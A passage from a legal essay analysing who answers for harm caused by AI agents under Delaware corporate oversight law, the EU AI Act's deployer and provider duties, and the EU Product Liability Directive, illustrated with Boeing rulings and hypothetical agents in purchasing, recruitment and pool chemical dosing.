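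The directors settled later that year. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), a later ruling by Zurn, records that the settlement gave Boeing $237.5 million and required extensive changes to its board. The company created a safety committee of directors, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the posts of chief executive and chair. The families were compensated separately. In 2025, for example, Boeing agreed with the Department of Justice to pay them and other beneficiaries another $444.5 million.

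The 2026 ruling is a useful comparison because it involves the same company and judge, after the board had acquired the controls it used to lack. On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused doorway) blew off a 737 at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Factory workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026.

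By 2024 the directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders argued that the board had ignored dozens of warnings, and as evidence they filled 95 pages with extracts from the resulting reports about defective parts, inexperienced workers, lost tools and poor records. Zurn replied that using the reports this way would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She held that a report counts as a red flag only if the directors saw it, it points so clearly to lawbreaking or some other disaster that ignoring it implies conscious neglect, and the danger resembles what later went wrong.

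Some of the reports came close to meeting these conditions. Boeing's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned formal action by the aviation regulator, but the shareholders couldn't show that the directors knew whether any of it concerned missing records of removed parts. The reports also covered employees who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. In 2023 management told the board that its efforts on this problem had not yet led to meaningful improvement. Zurn saw an ongoing risk that management was trying to reduce, and no sign that the board itself had to step in. It seems that directors can know for two years that a control is failing without being liable, provided that management is trying to fix it.

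This leniency has a good reason, because if shareholders could use every candid report against the directors, managers would have a reason to write fewer of them. Liability can create the same problem for an agent's logs. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) says that the decision should comfort companies that set ambitious targets and monitor them rigorously. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) still advises directors to check that their reporting gives them meaningful oversight. That advice is sensible, but the ruling itself gives directors little reason to follow it.

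### Officers answer for their own departments

At both Blue Bell and Boeing, managers knew things that the directors did not. In a case about McDonald's in January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight. It refused to dismiss a claim that the company's head of human resources had ignored warnings of sexual harassment. An officer's duty is usually limited to their own area, although the court noted that a chief executive's remit covers the whole company. The Association of Corporate Counsel thinks it unlikely, for example, that the head of human resources could have been liable for a food safety failure.

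Officers still benefit from the bad-faith requirement. In a later case about the company Teligent, the court let oversight claims proceed but dismissed a separate claim for breach of the duty of care, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

For AI agents, officers' oversight duty may matter more than directors', because the head of technology or compliance will usually see an agent's alerts long before any director does. Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight*, describes such an officer's job as ensuring that credible warnings are reported upwards, not guaranteeing that the technology will perform.

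### Losses without a breach of law

Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and its shareholders accused the directors of failing to monitor the risk. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2009. The bank had procedures for monitoring risk, and the court thought it almost impossible to judge in hindsight whether directors had weighed a business risk correctly. Directors may take large risks, since that is how companies make money, as long as they don't break the law.

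In the SolarWinds case of 2022, a Delaware court applied this distinction to computer security. Hackers had attacked the software company, and shareholders said that the board should have supervised its defences better. The court held that how much effort to put into stopping criminals is a business judgment for directors, unless a law or regulation requires particular steps. It added that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, though it could imagine an extreme case in which they might be. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2023.

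*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that AI might be the extreme case because some of its risks are so severe. This looks optimistic after the 2026 Boeing decision, in which Zurn treated an inexperienced workforce and repeated repairs as business risks even though Boeing builds airliners.

Because of this distinction, AI legislation can expand what Delaware directors are accountable for without any change in Delaware's own law. A board that leaves the post of human reviewer for the company's AI agent vacant is making a business decision if no statute requires a reviewer, but if a statute requires one, a board that knowingly leaves the post vacant is letting the company break the law.

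### A board with working dashboards

Suppose the fish distributor is a Delaware corporation. Its board approves the purchasing agent, and a committee of directors reviews a dashboard of the agent's activity every quarter. The directors also receive an alert whenever the agent does something unusual. Over six months they read five alerts and do nothing about them. The agent then places its 240 orders, and the company collapses.

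A claim that the board had no system would almost certainly fail, because the board had a committee, regular reports and a channel for warnings. The shareholders would gain little by showing that the dashboard left out the total value of the orders, since that is a complaint about the quality of the system.

The claim that the directors ignored warnings depends on what the alerts were about. If all five reported that the agent was buying more fish than the company could expect to sell, they concerned a business risk. The shareholders could argue that the alerts pointed to disaster, because Zurn's definition of a red flag includes signs that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". But the Citigroup and SolarWinds decisions weigh against that argument, and the shareholders would probably lose.

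Now suppose the alerts reported that the agent was accepting deliveries without the temperature records that food law requires, and customers later fell ill from fish that had been stored too warm. Food safety is as central to this company as it was to Blue Bell. The directors knew the company was continuing to break the law and did nothing, and the harm was of the kind the alerts had described. A court would probably let this claim go ahead.

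The directors could easily have protected themselves. If they had told management to fix the problem after the second alert, and management had adjusted the agent's instructions and reported back, the shareholders would have great difficulty proving bad faith, even if records had kept going missing. They would also struggle if the illness had come from mislabelled shellfish, a danger none of the alerts covered. If the alerts had gone only to the head of purchasing, the directors could not have ignored them, and the head of purchasing might be liable instead. But the shareholders could then argue that the board had no system for learning about food safety.

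The suit does not compensate the sick customers in any of these versions. The directors have a strong reason to create a committee and record their responses, but much less reason to find out whether those responses worked, so the gap between visible controls and real care also appears at the board level.

### How AI changes the evidence

The directors in this example at least received accurate alerts. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, March 2026), Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor at Boston University School of Law, writes about companies that use AI to decide what the board sees. He notes that companies already use AI to detect fraud, monitor compliance and filter employees' complaints. If such a system misses a danger, the directors receive no warning, so they cannot have consciously ignored one.

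Matera concludes that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. Directors don't need to understand how a model works, but they must make a real effort to supervise their reliance on it. Courts will therefore look at whether minutes show a substantive discussion of the system, whether anyone tested it and reviewed it periodically, and who was supposed to report its failures. He also identifies a second kind of red flag, a sign that the monitoring system itself is failing, such as an unexplained drop in alerts or a problem that regulators or whistleblowers raise but the system never found.

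*Stone* gives this argument less support than Matera suggests. He writes that liability in that case was based on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the court found no liability, and the shareholders had conceded that the board saw no red flags. The Boeing decision, five months after his article, weakens the argument further because a red flag now has to resemble the harm that follows. A report that a general monitoring system has started to miss things doesn't identify what it is missing. His argument is stronger for a system with a single legal purpose, such as detecting money laundering at a bank, where a fall in performance points to one kind of violation.

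AI may also make it easier to prove what directors knew, which is usually the hardest part of these cases. A dashboard can record which alerts each director opened and when. That record would help shareholders suing the directors who ignored five alerts, as well as directors defending themselves because they acted on the first one.

Meson goes further than Matera and calls the decision to deploy or build AI a "Caremark event" that exposes directors personally before anyone turns the system on. He limits the strictest duty to AI that bears on a core business or compliance risk, such as AI used to make lending decisions or detect money laundering. But a board that approves an agent after an ordinary discussion is far from acting in bad faith, so his warning seems more useful as advice than as a prediction of what courts will do.

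As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Shareholders have begun to make such claims elsewhere. In a derivative suit in a California federal court, they allege that the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, ignored warnings about unlawful training of AI models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Law360, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). That suit concerns how the company built its models, so even a ruling in the shareholders' favour might offer little guidance on harm that an agent causes in use.

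### Too large or too weak

Critics complain that the duty of oversight has outgrown its foundations. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) observes that an oversight suit now follows nearly every corporate fiasco, although courts have explained the doctrine less than almost any other of similar importance. Ebrahim (2025), in *Against Corporate Oversight*, challenges how courts assess oversight under a standard they developed before the digital era. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, studied every Delaware Caremark decision and found that courts rarely impose liability but that the doctrine has still reshaped what boards do, which suggests that its reputation is exaggerated.

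Shiman's finding also supports the reply that the duty is too weak to deter anyone. Meta's directors came closer than most to a judgment. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and others of ignoring warnings about Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and then using investors' money to pay a $5 billion fine. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that it was perhaps the first of a Caremark claim against a public company's director. The defendants settled a day later. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) reported that no shareholder had ever won by arguing that directors completely failed to oversee a company.

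Settlements transfer some of the loss away from shareholders, but the Boeing figures suggest that the share is small. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.2 billion in penalties and compensation to resolve a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. It recovered about a tenth of that amount, $237.5 million, through the directors' settlement. When insurers pay for the directors, the directors lose even less.

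The deterrent is weak, but it may have had some effect because boards overestimate it. If directors accept Shiman's account of how rarely courts find them liable, the fear that led them to set up committees could fade. Boeing's board, however, did more than set up a committee. It accepted delays to its production targets, and in October 2023 it authorised a $100 million investment in the struggling supplier that built most of each 737, before the door plug came off the following January.

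## The EU AI Act: what deployers must do and what happens when harm follows anyway

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, can make appointing a human reviewer a legal duty rather than a business decision. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and are divided between the system's provider and its deployer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, while the provider develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

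### When the duties begin and which agents they miss

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national supervisors were not ready in time. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

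Many agents will remain outside these duties even then. The fish distributor's purchasing agent is one, because Annex III does not list buying stock and the agent is not a safety component of any product. The Act would not have required the distributor to keep a log or appoint a reviewer. The distributor would have had to support its staff's "AI literacy", but under the 2026 amendments a company does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

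Older agents can also be exempt. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model, and customers can keep using it, without any of the new duties until the design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline to comply, 2 August 2030. Providers therefore have a reason to start selling their agents before December 2027 and to avoid significant design changes afterwards, even if those changes would make the agents safer.

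Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, which makes it hard to say how long the agent can keep this exemption. The European Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on the related question of when a change counts as a "substantial modification", according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The amendments also moved machinery, including AI-controlled factory machines, out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Act exempts purely military systems and systems built only for scientific research, and people who use an agent for private purposes have no deployer duties.

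The Commission, however, reads the rules within Annex III broadly. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a recruitment tool as potentially high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers several agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so an employer could not avoid the Act by splitting CVs and interview invitations between two agents. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

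### Article 26, duty by duty

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The table sorts the main ones, as they appear on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, by whether they require a control to exist, to run or to work.

| Duty | What an inspector can check | Exists, runs or works |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | Whether the deployer has measures to ensure that staff use the system as instructed | Exists and runs |
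| Assign human overseers | Whether someone holds the post and has the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Exists |
| Use suitable input data | Whether the data the deployer controls are relevant and sufficiently representative | Works |
| Monitor the system | Whether someone watches it in the way the instructions describe | Runs |
| Suspend a risky system | Whether the deployer stopped using it and warned others once it had reason to see a risk | Runs |
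| Report serious incidents | Whether the deployer immediately told the provider and then the authorities | Runs |
| Keep logs | Whether the logs under its control go back at least six months | Exists |
| Give notice | Whether workers, and the people the system helps to make decisions about, know of it | Exists |

Article 26 requires deployers to assign overseers who are competent, trained and authorised, so getting someone's signature is not enough. Assigning a purchasing manager who had no power to stop the fish orders would not have satisfied this duty. But an overseer who meets these requirements can still miss most of the system's errors, and Article 26 does not set a share that she has to catch.

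Only the duty on input data directly requires something to be good enough for its purpose, and it covers only data that the deployer controls. An employer might have to answer for an outdated job description that it gave a recruitment agent, but not for the data on which the provider trained the agent.

The duty to suspend comes closest to accountability for outcomes. It applies when the deployer has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, so following them is no excuse for failing to suspend it. This is stricter than the standard Delaware applied to Boeing's directors. Its weakness is that a deployer that watches the system less closely will have less reason to consider it dangerous, so the duty is less likely to apply.

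The duty to report an incident depends on the definition of a serious incident. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act, covers four kinds of result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination can fall under the last category, but an agent that rejects a qualified applicant because it misread a date has probably not caused a serious incident.

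If banks and other financial institutions comply with the internal governance rules in financial services law, the Act treats their duty to monitor the AI system as fulfilled. They can prove that they followed those rules instead of proving that they monitored the system.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to write an assessment. The assessment must name the groups at risk and describe what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, and let deployers cross-refer to their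 existing data protection assessments. These changes save work, but they also make it easier to complete the assessment without thinking much about the system.

### The provider designs the oversight and the deployer staffs it

Deployers can supervise an agent only if it was built to allow supervision, so Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

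The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organise its staff and resources to do so.

This division is sensible, but it can make it hard to tell who is responsible when oversight fails. Suppose a provider builds a button that lets a recruiter reverse any rejection, and an employer assigns one well-trained recruiter to an agent that rejects 800 people a day. The provider can show that its system allows a person to intervene, and the employer can show that it appointed a competent person with authority to do so. Neither article states how many decisions one person can reasonably review. A regulator could hold the employer responsible by arguing that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time, or hold the provider responsible by arguing that a system whose overseer sees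 800 rejections a day can't be "effectively overseen" under Article 14.

A deployer sometimes takes over the provider's duties as well. Under Article 25 this happens if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, in a way that the provider's original assessment did not plan for;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

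The change of purpose matters most for agents, because many are sold for general office work. An employer that tells such an agent to rank job applicants may become the provider of a recruitment system. It would then have to assess the system's risks, test its accuracy and prepare its technical documentation, even though it did not build the agent and may have no access to the model.

The 2026 amendments partly address this problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must now give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer could include that restriction in its terms of use for every customer. An employer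 that ignored this restriction would take on all of a provider's duties with little of the information needed to perform them.

That outcome might be fair to a developer whose customer ignored a plain warning. But it does little for the applicants, since the organisation that now answers for the system's design knows least about it. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of AI systems and models to agree in writing what help they will give the provider of a high-risk system that uses them. It is unclear whether the employer could rely on that paragraph after ignoring the warning. The AI Office's coming guidelines also cover responsibilities along the supply chain, so they may answer this.

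### What a breach costs

Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to most breaches by providers. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" and added fines for companies that fail to cooperate as Article 25 requires.

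A company with a turnover of €4 million therefore faces a fine of at most €120,000. A fine of about that size led the $4 million firm in the earlier example to buy visible controls but not hidden care. As in that example, authorities can impose the fine before anyone is hurt.

Under the Act, authorities can fine a deployer only if it breached its duties, however much harm its agent caused. When they set the amount, they consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage those people suffered and what the company did to reduce that damage.

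The provider and the deployer may also answer to different authorities. If one company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office alone supervises that provider, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and justice. National authorities still supervise its customers. A national authority that suspects the provider of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must respond within four months. Any fines the AI Office collects go into the EU's budget.

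### A recruitment agent that rejects the wrong people

Suppose that in February 2028 a chain of garden centres needs 600 seasonal workers and receives 9,000 applications. It uses an agent that came onto the market a month earlier and whose provider also trained the underlying model. The agent reads each application, emails the applicant with questions and decides who gets an interview. The chain follows the provider's instructions, writes accurate job descriptions, keeps the logs and tells applicants about the agent. As the instructions recommend, a trained recruiter who can overrule the agent checks a sample of its rejections every day.

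The agent treats a gap of more than a year in someone's work history as a sign of unreliability. It rejects 400 people who met every requirement for the job. About 250 of them are women who had taken time off to raise children, and some of the others had been seriously ill. The agent gives a plausible reason for each rejection in the recruiter's sample, such as another candidate's longer recent experience, so she overrules none of them. The chain fills its 600 posts without noticing the problem.

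The national authority cannot fine the chain, which has breached none of its duties under the Act. The provider, however, must examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the AI Office can fine it if it failed to do so. But the provider may have examined the data competently and still missed this pattern, perhaps because gaps in employment meant something different in its data.

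Even then, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 82 requires a market surveillance authority to make the provider or another responsible company remove the risk. So compliance does not entitle anyone to keep running a harmful agent. This is a form of accountability for outcomes, but it only prevents future harm. The authority can have the agent corrected before next year's applications, but its order does not compensate the 400 people who lost this year's jobs.

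The applicants have three rights under the Act. Article 26 entitles them to know that the system was involved in the decision, and a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that the deployer should tell them about their right to an explanation. Article 86 grants that right for decisions that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant in that position can ask the chain what role the agent played and what the main elements of the decision were. Under Article 85 she can complain to a market surveillance authority, but only if she has grounds to think somebody broke the Act. The authority must take her complaint into account, but it does not have to give her a ruling and cannot award her damages.

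An explanation may still help her sue under other laws. It might show that the agent gave weight to her career break, which she could hardly discover on her own. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents about the system through the market surveillance authority. She should not wait too long, because the chain may be entitled to delete its logs after six months.

### What other law gives the applicants

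The women have a good claim under Directive 2006/54/EC, the EU's law on equal treatment of men and women at work. It prohibits apparently neutral criteria that put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A rule against career breaks would be hard to justify for seasonal work in a garden centre. Once the women show facts that suggest discrimination, the chain has to prove that there was none.

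The chain's full compliance with Article 26 is no defence, because the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that a country that makes employers liable in damages for sex discrimination cannot make that liability depend on proof of fault. The compensation may be small, though, because the directive lets countries cap it for applicants whose only loss was that the employer did not consider their application. That would cover any woman who would not have got one of the 600 jobs anyway.

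People with a long-term illness may have a similar claim if the illness counts as a disability. A man the agent rejected for spending fourteen months sailing has no such protection. His best hope is probably the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means and entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. Since the recruiter saw only a sample, the agent arguably made most of the rejections alone. He would still have to prove that the breach caused him a loss, which would not be easy with 9,000 applicants for 600 jobs. EU product liability law would not help him, since it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not missing out on a job.

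### Whether the split leaves a gap

The case supports an argument that the Act gives the duty to look for bias to the company that knows less about how the agent will be used. The provider has to look for biases before it sells the agent, when it does not yet know which jobs, countries and applicants the agent will deal with. The deployer does know this, and one of the recitals that Mishcon de Reya reproduces states that deployers are best placed to understand how a system will be used and can identify risks that nobody foresaw during development. Yet the deployer's main duties are to follow the provider's instructions and to monitor the system based on them. If the instructions do not mention career breaks, neither company has a clear duty to find the problem.

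The 2026 amendments made this omission explicit for bias. The garden centre chain could easily compare rejection rates for men and women, but it would need health data, which EU law protects strictly, to find out whether the agent disadvantaged people who had been ill. A new Article 4a lets deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards, but states that it creates no obligation to do so. If the Act were the only law, it would be cheaper for a deployer not to test, because the results might force it to suspend the agent in the middle of the hiring season.

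Defenders of the Act can reply that it was always meant to work alongside other laws. It is a safety regulation, like the EU's rules for lifts and toys, meant to prevent harm across a whole market. Its ninth recital states that people's existing rights to compensation remain fully applicable. The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make lawsuits over AI easier, though it withdrew the proposal in 2025. On this view, compensation for applicants is a matter for other laws, not Article 26.

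The reply fits Shavell's conclusion that regulation and liability usually work best together. Here the liability comes from equality law, under which the garden centre chain may owe money to 250 women regardless of Article 26. The chain therefore has good reason to compare rejection rates even though no inspector will ask it to.

However, this reply works only where another law provides compensation. It is persuasive for discrimination, where liability does not depend on fault and the employer carries much of the burden of proof. It is much weaker for the man who went sailing, or for applicants whom an agent rejects at random because it misreads their forms. They bear their own losses, and the chain has little financial reason to prevent those losses as long as it can fill its posts. The Act's designers could reasonably leave compensation to other laws, but that does not mean those laws cover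 every harm.

### Four responsibilities inside one provider

The EU has also tried to divide responsibility within a single company. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how their providers can comply. The code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and their "systemic" risks, which could affect the public at large. Commitment 8 in that chapter deals with who inside the provider is responsible for managing those risks.

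The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published in October, interprets this commitment. Providers must define and allocate four responsibilities. The text of the *Code of Practice* (2025) describes the tasks and gives examples of who might hold them:

- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks, for example through a committee of the board.
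- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. The owners should be executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research.
- **Risk support and monitoring:** helping the owners and checking on them, for example through a chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development.
- **Risk assurance:** giving the board an independent view of whether the processes are adequate, for example through internal auditors.

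This arrangement avoids some of the problems with the split between provider and deployer. The executive who decides how fast to develop a model also owns its risks, so the person with the most knowledge has the duty to act on it. The assurance role includes checking whether the processes are adequate, which is more than most of Article 26 requires. All four roles answer to the same board, so if the head of research and the chief risk officer blame each other after an incident, someone above both can decide between them. The garden centre chain and the company that sold it the agent have no such shared superior.

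Such a route to the board might have helped at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. But owning a risk under the code means managing it. The code doesn't make the owner pay if the harm occurs, and it gives victims no claim against her or her employer.

Under the commitment, the people who hold these responsibilities must also get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and the provider must promote a healthy risk culture. The Commission's report concentrates on the allocation of the four roles, the area it describes as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. A checklist can help a regulator see whether a company has an assurance function and whom it reports to, but it is less reliable for learning whether the head of research has ever delayed a model because of what the auditors found.

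## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation without proof of fault

The AI Act leaves compensation for people harmed by AI systems to other laws, and the EU rewrote one of those laws in 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate people the product injures, even if nobody was careless. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that first reach the EU market or go into use there on or after that date.

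The new directive's original text covered products sold "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive covers only those sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025), which took effect in May 2026, changed the new directive's date to 8 December.

### When software is defective

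The 1985 directive did not mention software, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explicitly lists software as a product. According to its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, software includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

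The directive does not treat information as a product, so a publisher is not liable under it for a dangerous mistake in an e-book. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that induces someone to self-harm as an example of what the directive covers, but a developer might argue that the harmful text was only information. That argument would not apply to an agent that causes harm by opening a valve or deleting a folder.

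A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use and misuse it, which other products it will be connected to, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. According to one recital, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias argued that a manufacturer could not fairly be held responsible for a learning machine because its behaviour was unpredictable, whereas the EU treats that unpredictability as part of what the manufacturer chose to sell.

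Victims still have to show a defect, so the directive falls short of the strict liability in the earlier numerical example. Suppose an agent that adjusts insulin pumps makes one dangerous error in a million doses, and a careful nurse makes ten. A court that looked only at the single overdose would probably find a defect, but a court that looked at the agent's whole record might decide that the public can't expect a lower error rate. The manufacturer would then have something close to a defence of reasonable care. The recital on unexpected behaviour supports the first approach, but the directive doesn't settle the question.

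Warnings are not enough to make a dangerous product safe. The directive's recitals state that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice that an agent "can make mistakes" should not help much. National law can reach a similar result where the directive does not apply. In 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-generated summaries in its search results, despite the warnings to users. Such summaries are arguably information, which the directive does not cover, but the directive does not prevent such claims under national law.

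### Who pays, and for which losses

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes a company that puts its own name on someone else's product. The maker of a defective component is also liable. If a start-up builds a household agent on a large developer's model and the model itself is defective, the victim can collect full compensation from either company. This partly solves the problem of firms that cannot pay, because the developer may have money when the start-up does not. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the start-up's design or instructions, for example because the start-up gave the agent clearly unreasonable permissions.

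The directive exempts free software developed outside any business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a warehouse company may be liable, but only for physical goods. A person who subscribes online to an American agent may find no importer and no warehouse, and would then have to sue the American company. Shops and some online marketplaces are liable only if no manufacturer, importer, representative or warehouse company in the EU can be identified and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month.

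The list does not include ordinary deployers. Suppose a hotel uses an agent to dose the chlorine in its pool. One night the agent adds far too much, the night manager ignores the alarm, and six guests go to hospital. Under the directive, they can sue the agent's manufacturer but not the hotel. A third party's mistake does not reduce liability for a defective product, so the manufacturer owes the guests no less because the night manager ignored the alarm. National law determines whether the manufacturer can then recover some of the money from the hotel. It also governs any claim the guests bring against the hotel, which will usually require them to prove negligence.

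The hotel would become a defendant if it had built the agent for its own use, or if it had substantially modified the agent outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service. Turning an agent meant for ordering towels into one that handles chemicals would be a substantial modification. Merely using the agent badly would not make the hotel a defendant.

Only people can claim, and only for some kinds of loss.

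| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| A person's property, even if she also uses it for work | Yes |
| Property used only for work | No |
| The defective product itself | No |
| Private data that the product destroys or corrupts | Yes |
| Data used for work, even partly | No |
| Financial loss without any of the covered damage | No |
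| Discrimination or a breach of privacy alone | No |

If a photographer uses her camera for both weddings and family holidays, the directive therefore covers the camera but not any photographs that she also uses for work. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

The directive is meant to compensate covered losses in full. Countries may not cap compensation, and manufacturers cannot exclude it in their terms of use. Under the old rules, claimants had to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) lists this deduction among the rules that no longer apply. National law still governs compensation for pain and suffering.

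### Getting the evidence

People harmed by an AI agent rarely know how it works, and the company that does know is reluctant to tell them. So once a claimant has shown enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile or sort the material so that the court can understand it. The judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing.

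The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court must presume the defect or the link in several situations.

| What the court has before it | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | A defect |
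| The product is defective, and this defect typically causes this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or link is likely | The defect, the link or both |

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The last will probably matter most for AI. A claimant has to give arguments that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove that it is or explain which features of the AI system make it difficult.

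Businesses dislike the vagueness of "excessively difficult". Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The national bills could add to the uncertainty. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, although the directive doesn't clearly allow them to vary the threshold.

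The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. This limit matters for agents. In the hotel example, the record of the alarm and of what the night manager did with it might be on the hotel's computer, and the guests would then have to use national procedural law to get it.

A manufacturer cannot disclose logs that it never kept. If a law required the product to be able to record its operation, then under the recitals the missing equipment is a breach that leads to a presumption of defect. If no law required this, the manufacturer of an agent without logs may be better off than one whose detailed logs reveal the defect. The claimant can still argue that the lack of records makes proof excessively difficult.

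### Breaking a safety rule and obeying one

Under the directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, but compliance is only one of the circumstances the court considers. A product must meet the public's legitimate expectations as well as the legal requirements, so a compliant product can still be defective.

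The directive allows one narrow defence based on compliance. The manufacturer must prove that the product is defective because it complied with the law. For example, if a regulation required every household agent to unlock the front door whenever a smoke alarm sounded, and a burglar used a false alarm to get in, the manufacturer could rely on this defence. Meeting every rule does not by itself protect a manufacturer that sells a dangerous agent.

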